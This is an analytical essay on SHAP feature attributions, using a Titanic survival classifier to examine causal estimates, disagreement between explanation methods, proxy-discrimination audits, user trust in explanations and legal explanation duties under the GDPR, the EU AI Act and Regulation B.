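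Hall (1986), in *Social Class and Survival on the S.S. Titanic*, found broadly the same pattern by sex and class as the Kaggle counts. Frey, Savage and Torgler (2011), in *Behavior under Extreme Conditions*, analysed all 2,207 people aboard and called the disaster a "quasi-natural field experiment". That description fits the collision, which happened regardless of who was aboard. It fits ticket class less well, because passengers chose their class according to their means, and richer people may have differed in other ways that helped them survive. Frey and colleagues found the highest survival rate among women with children. In a related working paper, Frey and Savage reported that British passengers were more likely to die than those of other nations.

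### A causal effect of 0.576

In *Discovering Reliable Causal Rules*, Budhathoki, Boley and Vreeken (2020) estimated a causal effect from the Kaggle table. Their program searches for the rule with the largest effect on survival. The top rule was being a woman in first or second class, with an estimated effect of 0.576.

The raw counts are enough to reproduce this figure. Of the 170 women in first and second class, 161 survived, compared with 181 of the other 721 passengers. The method adds an imaginary survivor and an imaginary victim to each group, which gives 162/172 − 182/723 = 0.690. It then subtracts a margin for sampling error, 1/√172 + 1/√723 = 0.113. The result is 0.577, the same as the published figure apart from rounding. The estimate is a cautious version of an ordinary difference in survival rates, and it is causal only if four assumptions hold:

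- Survival does not cause any of the features in the rules.
- The features do not cause any of the control variables.
- The features do not cause each other.
- No unobserved variable affects the features.

Budhathoki and colleagues used no control variables, because they saw no column that affected both survival and another feature. The other three assumptions must also hold. Survival certainly did not cause sex or class. To keep the features from causing each other, they dropped the passenger's title, which follows from sex, and the fare, because they held that fare causes class. Class more plausibly determined fare, since passengers chose a class and paid its price, but either direction is a reason to keep only one of the two columns. They still kept both age and the number of siblings or spouses aboard, although age surely affects whether a person has a spouse. Wealth, which no column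 records, affected class, and this would bias the estimate if wealth also helped people survive in ways unrelated to their ticket.

Even if all four assumptions held, 0.576 would not be the effect on any particular passenger, because the comparison group combines third-class women with men of every class. In the raw data, the survival rate of the women in the rule is 45 percentage points higher than that of third-class women and 68 points higher than that of men in first and second class. The next two rules in the ranking each add a limit, one of at most two parents or children and the other of at most two siblings or spouses. Each limit excludes only two or three of the 170 women, so these rules add almost no evidence for "women and children first", though Budhathoki and colleagues see them as support for it.

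It is also unclear what changing a passenger's sex would mean. A more useful question is what would have happened to the same women if the crew had treated them like men. Researchers cannot answer this from the *Titanic* data, because the order to save women and children covered the whole ship.

### Women's survival on other ships

Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, compared 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011 that together involved more than 15,000 people. They chose peacetime wrecks of passenger ships that carried at least 100 people, where lists gave the sex of survivors and victims, and where at least 5% of people survived and at least 5% died. They also included the *Lusitania*, torpedoed in wartime in 1915, because earlier research had covered it. Their main analysis leaves out the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania* because those two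 ships had inspired the hypotheses.

On the other 16 ships, 17.9% of women survived, compared with 34.6% of men. The regression compares people on the same ship, so differences in weather or severity between disasters do not produce this gap. When Elinder and Erixson analysed each of the 18 ships separately, women had a clear advantage only on the *Titanic* and the *Birkenhead* (where they made up 1.4% of the passengers), and a clear disadvantage on 11 ships. On the ferry *Estonia* in 1994, 5.4% of women and 22% of men survived, according to The Hindu's *Male chivalry at sea a 'myth'*.

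A classifier trained on these 16 ships would therefore probably give a woman a negative SHAP value for sex, whereas the *Titanic* classifier gives the third-class woman +0.276. Both values would be correct for their own data. The *Titanic*'s positive value depends on what people did there, and being female did not by itself raise the chance of survival at sea.

The most obvious difference is the captain's order on the *Titanic* that women and children go first. Officers reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. In the regression that tests all the hypotheses together, such an order improved women's survival relative to men's by 9.6 percentage points. When Elinder and Erixson tested the order by itself, the improvement was 1.9 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. These estimates are uncertain because only three of the 16 ships had the order and captains did not give it at random.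 Both are far smaller than the gap of more than 50 points on the *Titanic*, which suggests that issuing the order was not enough and that enforcing it may have mattered more.

Another explanation is how long the ship took to sink. The *Titanic* took 160 minutes and the *Lusitania* less than 20. Both captains ordered women and children to be saved first, but women had no clear advantage on the *Lusitania*. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, first-class passengers did best on the *Titanic* but worst on the *Lusitania*. The researchers whose work it describes think people act more selfishly when a ship sinks quickly. But across their larger set of ships, Elinder and Erixson found that women did about equally badly relative to men in quick and slow sinkings.

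A SHAP analysis of the *Titanic* passengers could not have identified the order or the slow sinking as causes. Both were the same for everyone aboard, so a column for either would have the same value in every row. A model cannot learn from such a column, so the column's SHAP value would be zero for every passenger.

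## When can SHAP values justify what a model does?

Suppose an insurer in 1912 sold cover only to passengers whom the two-feature classifier gave at least a 50% chance of survival. It would accept a woman in third class, whose predicted probability is exactly 50%, and refuse a man in third class, whose predicted probability is 13.5%. If the man asked why, the insurer could show him his SHAP values of −0.158 for being male and −0.091 for travelling third class.

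By giving this answer as a justification, the insurer is claiming that the model's output depends on the man's sex and class, that these are acceptable grounds for refusing him, and that he can use the answer, for example to find an error or get a different result. SHAP values are good evidence for part of the first claim and much weaker evidence for the others.

### Are the stated reasons the model's own?

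Under the marginal function, a column that the model ignores gets zero, so the man's nonzero values for sex and class show that the model uses both. But people usually read more into a SHAP value, taking a positive value for age to mean that the output rises, or falls, with age near the passenger's own age.

A theorem in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly this inference can fail. It covers every method that is complete and linear, properties also called efficiency and additivity, so it applies to Shapley values.

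A model with a single feature shows the problem. Suppose a third of the passengers are 10 years old, a third are 30 and a third are 50, and three models predict survival from age alone:

| Output near age 30 | Age 10 | Age 29 | Age 30 | Age 31 | Age 50 | Average output | SHAP value at age 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with age | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Falls with age | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
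| Rises with age | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

If a model uses only age, the SHAP value for a 30-year-old passenger is the model's output at age 30 minus its average output. It doesn't show how the output changes between ages 29 and 31. A value of +0.10 can come from a model whose output rises with age or from one whose output falls, and a model whose output rises with age can give a positive or negative value.

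Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a rule that uses only the attributions to predict whether the output rises or falls near a case does no better than random guessing. The share of rises it detects and the share of falls it detects then add up to at most 100%, which is the total for a coin toss.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be continuous, like age or fare. Sex has only two values, and in a model that uses sex alone, a woman's SHAP value is 0.648 times the gap between the outputs for women and men, because 64.8% of the passengers are men. Anyone who knows that share can work out the gap from the SHAP value. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to change its behavior near one case and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but logistic regression does not, because one coefficient fixes the direction of each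 feature's effect everywhere.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, because nobody expects a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. That objection is fair for very complicated models, but each model in the table has at most three straight segments. *Sum-of-Parts* also shows that attribution can fail for very simple functions when some features are correlated, and proposes giving credit to groups of features instead of single ones.

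The theorem shows that SHAP values can fail at this task, not that they always do. It concerns what a reader can infer from one method's output, so Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they cite it as proof that disagreement between explanation methods is unavoidable.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. Running it at ages 29 and 31 shows whether the output rises near age 30. Running it with the refused man's class changed shows whether a better ticket would get him insured. The model gives 0.157 for second class and 0.369 for first, so no ticket would get him to 50%. This can't be worked out from his SHAP value for class, which is −0.091.

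### When explanations disagree

If two reasonable methods give different reasons for the same prediction, an insurer could choose the more convenient explanation. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six explanation methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) adds that practitioners settle these disagreements with ad hoc rules.

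A Titanic model from 2025 seems to be an extreme case. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* uses LIME to explain the model's predictions for two passengers, a 19-year-old man in third class who died and a 17-year-old woman in first class who survived. Class and sex are the strongest factors for both. The paper also includes a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much of the variation in the model's output comes from each feature. Class, age and the number of siblings or spouses contribute most, while sex is among the weakest features, along with fare and the number of parents or children.

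When two explanation methods seem to disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking first that both explain the same output and use the same features, then that they treat unknown features in the same way and use the same reference cases, and finally measuring each method's approximation error. The methods truly disagree only if the difference remains after all these checks. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* follows the last step in its own experiment by measuring the random noise in SHAP and LIME alongside the effect of grouping numbers into bands.

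The Titanic conflict fails the first check because LIME explained two passengers, while the sensitivity analysis covered the whole range of possible inputs. The model had two columns for sex, "female" and "male", and the sensitivity analysis scored them separately. If a model relies equally on both, each column moves the output half as much as a single sex column would, and so accounts for a quarter as much variance. The analysis also varies each feature over its full range, which probably exaggerates the effect of large families, since 92% of the passengers in the Kaggle table had at most one sibling or spouse aboard. The low rank of sex is therefore weak evidence about why the model predicted that the 19-year-old would die.

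*XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on the German Credit data, a standard set of loan applications. The three agree on the loan's duration and amount, the state of the applicant's checking account and some categories of savings. On other features, they sometimes differ in size or even in sign. When they differ, *XALIGN* recommends looking more closely before acting on a prediction. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so the most likely causes of a difference between them are sampling error or the use of different value functions, background rows or output scales.

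Disagreement can also come from the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies one explanation method to different types of model whose predictions agree, and finds different attributions. The models really do use their inputs differently, so this is not a fault in SHAP, but it does weaken a justification. If an equally accurate model would have refused the man for other reasons, the stated reasons depend partly on the insurer's choice of model.

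Even retraining the same type of model can change which features SHAP ranks highest. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. Over 20 training runs that differ only in their random seed, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the rest of the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

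They also proved that no ranking method can avoid the problem. Suppose some training runs produce a model that relies more on income, and others produce one that relies more on the debt ratio. A ranking that always reflects the model has to change from run to run, so a stable ranking must contradict some of the models. Declaring a tie is the only way to avoid both problems, but it leaves the ranking incomplete. Their remedy, DASH, trains at least 25 models, averages their SHAP importances, and reports ties between features that it cannot separate. The averages are much more stable, but they describe all of these models together, and the lender used only one of them to turn the applicant down.

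For Titanic models, this is mainly a problem for the lower ranks, such as those of fare and age. Sex ranks well above class in all six published models, and a new random seed is unlikely to change that.

### Are the reasons acceptable?

The largest of the refused man's SHAP values is for his sex. Sex belongs in any description of who survived the *Titanic*, but a lender in the United States may not use it to refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination on the basis of sex and age, among other grounds, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The SHAP value is −0.158 in either setting, so it can show that a model uses sex but not whether the model should.

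An insurer that wanted to stop using sex might delete the column. This often fails because other columns are proxies for it. Suppose the table has a title column with two entries, Mr and Mrs, and a new classifier uses title and class. It makes exactly the same prediction for every passenger as the old one did. If an auditor adds the sex column back for the explanation, the third-class man gets these values:

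| Value function | Sex | Title | Ticket class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −0.158 | −0.091 |
| Conditional | −0.083 | −0.083 | −0.083 |

An auditor who checked only the marginal value for sex, which is exactly zero, would approve a model that treats men and women as differently as before. (In the conditional row, the value for class matches the other two only by coincidence.)

Cohort Shapley gives the same result here as the conditional function. Mase and colleagues point out that it works even if the lender trained the model on data without the protected attribute, as long as the auditor has the attribute.

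However, a nonzero SHAP value for sex does not prove discrimination. Even when a classifier uses only ticket class, the third-class man's value for sex is −0.008, because men held cheaper tickets on average. Someone still has to decide whether class is a legitimate reason for the prediction.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes another test, the Equal Treatment Inspector, which trains a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from the first model's SHAP values. If the second classifier does better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently, even if it accepts the same share of each. For example, one feature could raise women's scores and another lower them, so that the two effects cancel out.

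The classifier that uses title would fail this test, because the marginal value for title is positive for every woman and negative for every man. The classifier that uses only class would fail too. If we pick a woman and a man at random from the Kaggle table, the woman's SHAP value for class is higher 57% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. The test therefore detects any link between the reasons and the group, including links many people would accept.

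These audits are also unstable when the data contain close substitutes, such as sex and title, because the marginal values depend on which of them the model uses after a particular training run. Caraker and colleagues therefore consider SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination unreliable when features are strongly correlated. Grouping the columns solves the problem only if the auditor knows which ones belong together. People can also deliberately make the explanations of a discriminatory model look harmless, so a SHAP chart that shows no sign of discrimination is not enough on its own to rule it out.

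### Do the reasons help people decide?

Many organizations use SHAP values to help employees review a model's scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of this use, compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in unknown features. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five data sets on maternal health, loans, home-equity credit, income and card fraud.

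For each case, participants saw the model's risk score. They usually also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short automatic statements such as "Age value of 70 is high". In the control condition they saw no explanation, but the screen was otherwise the same in every condition. They then decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and the explanation as clear or confusing.

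The results are odds ratios, in which 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are compared with no explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation. To produce the SHAP values quickly, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the slower KernelSHAP. The last column shows how often the network and KernelSHAP agreed on the most important feature.

| How unknown features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Same top feature as the slower calculation |
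|---|---|---|---|---|
| From real cases similar to this one (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
| From altered cases with a different outcome (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
| With average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| From cases whose scores fall in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| From other cases, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
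| From other cases, all features together (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| With random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |

None of the eight versions made decisions reliably more accurate. Several made people more confident, and the conditional version had the largest effect. Its odds ratio of 1.58 means that if half of the participants felt strongly confident without an explanation, about 61% would with one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was far off, an error that explanations should ideally help them notice.

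The last column makes the gain in confidence more worrying. The two versions that raised confidence most also had charts that most often showed a different top feature from the slower calculation, so people became more confident in reasons that were less likely to be right.

The experiment's standard errors for accuracy are large. For the conditional version, the results are compatible with anything from a 32% fall to a 44% rise in the odds of a correct decision, so a moderate benefit is possible. Only five participants were professionals, though their accuracy was about the same as everyone else's. The experiment also did not test whether people get better at using explanations over months of work.

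Computer scientists often judge explanations by formal measures, such as how concentrated the values are on a few features or how quickly the prediction changes when the top features are removed. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that these measures did not predict which explanations people found clear or gained confidence from. Explanations concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence. The researchers recommend using such measures to debug explanations, not to predict how helpful people will find them.

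The finding about confidence fits an older result. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two tools, including the shap library. Many trusted the charts too much, and few could accurately describe what they showed. The study is partly dated because software and training have changed, but it covered people who build models, while the 2026 audit covered people who use them to make decisions.

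### What the law asks of an explanation

Someone turned down by a model may have a legal right to an explanation. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions that concern them. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in its Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling of February 27, 2025, in a case where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment.

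When a company automates a credit assessment, its explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, according to the ruling as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The Court held that a complex formula is not enough, and suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

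SHAP values do not answer that question. A second-class ticket would have raised the refused man's probability to 15.7% and a first-class one to 36.9%, both still too low for cover. Being a woman would have raised it to 50%, which is enough. A SHAP chart can add useful detail about the procedure if it uses the marginal function. A conditional chart could attribute the result to information that the company's model never used, which fits badly with the words "actually applied".

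Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems can also ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that, unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, this right also covers cases in which a human makes the final decision.

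It is not entirely clear when Article 86 applies. The Act's general application date was August 2, 2026, but shortly before then the EU amended the Act with a law known as the AI Omnibus. National Law Review reports that this law came into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed the obligations for systems used in areas such as employment and credit assessment to December 2, 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general date is otherwise unchanged. On a literal reading, the right in Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026. But Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in one of the postponed sections, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

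The postponed sections also include Article 13, which requires providers to tell the companies that use their systems about known circumstances that could create risks. Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable SHAP rankings are such a circumstance. If they are right, providers of credit-scoring systems will have to start disclosing the instability in December 2027.

In the United States, the main rule is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under the official commentary, these reasons must be factors that the scoring system actually used. Lenders can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed.

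For a scorecard that adds up points, comparing an applicant with all applicants gives exactly the marginal SHAP values, with all applicants as the background data. Comparing the applicant with those who only just passed is the same calculation with a different background, and this can change the reasons. Compared with all 891 passengers, the refused man gets −0.158 for sex and −0.091 for class. The passengers who only just qualify for insurance are the third-class women, at exactly 50%. Compared with them, he gets −0.365 for sex and zero for class, so class would not be a reason for refusing him.

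The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, changed it in 2026, but not on this point. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that since July 21, 2026 the regulation no longer includes the "effects test", under which a neutral rule could be illegal because it harmed a protected group. The other changes concern special credit programs and discouraging people from applying. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the consumer-law center NCLC, criticizes the changes as a serious weakening of the law.

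Lenders must still give reasons for their decisions, but a conditional SHAP value that reveals a proxy for sex now has less legal weight under Regulation B, because an unequal effect is no longer enough to prove discrimination. Someone would have to show that the lender treated people differently because of their sex, and a SHAP value does not show intent. Using sex itself as a reason is still illegal.

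### The checklist applied to one passenger

Sarpong and Commey end their survey with a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes an additive explanation. One of their own examples is a credit model with 14 columns, for which they report 1,000 background rows and a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt ratio. This is what the checklist looks like for the refused man:

| Item | Entry for the third-class man |
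|---|---|
| R1. Model and output | The two-feature classifier, which outputs the survival rate of Kaggle passengers with the same sex and class. The explained output is his probability of survival, 0.135. |
| R2. Features and display | Sex and ticket class, one column each. Values are signed and in probability. |
| R3. Reference cases | All 891 Kaggle passengers, with an average output of 0.384. |
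| R4. Value function | Marginal. |
| R5. Coalitions | All four, with no sampling. |
| R6. Axioms | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity. A column that the classifier ignores gets zero. |
| R7. Approximation error | None, apart from rounding. The values are −0.158 for sex and −0.091 for class. |
| R8. Sanity check | If we shuffle the survival column and rebuild the classifier, the values are typically about 0.013 in size for sex and 0.016 for class. The real values are much larger, so they reflect patterns in the data. |
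| R9. Faithfulness and stability | Hiding his sex raises the expected output from 0.135 to 0.264, and hiding his class raises it to 0.197, which matches the ranking. Resampling the passengers typically moves the value for sex by 0.014 and the value for class by 0.013. |
| R10. Known problems | Sex and class are correlated, and the conditional values are −0.151 and −0.097. The values describe the classifier and are not causal effects on survival. |

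Most published Titanic explanations omit several of these entries. The tutorial that explains Braund's prediction, for example, gives the model, the features and the output scale, but not the value function, a sanity check or a measure of stability. Readers can't tell from the chart that the software used the path-dependent method.

Sarpong and Commey's checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard, and it covers the calculation more than the decision. An insurer would also have to state that its cutoff was 50%, that no ticket would have put this man above it, and that it was willing to refuse people because of their sex.
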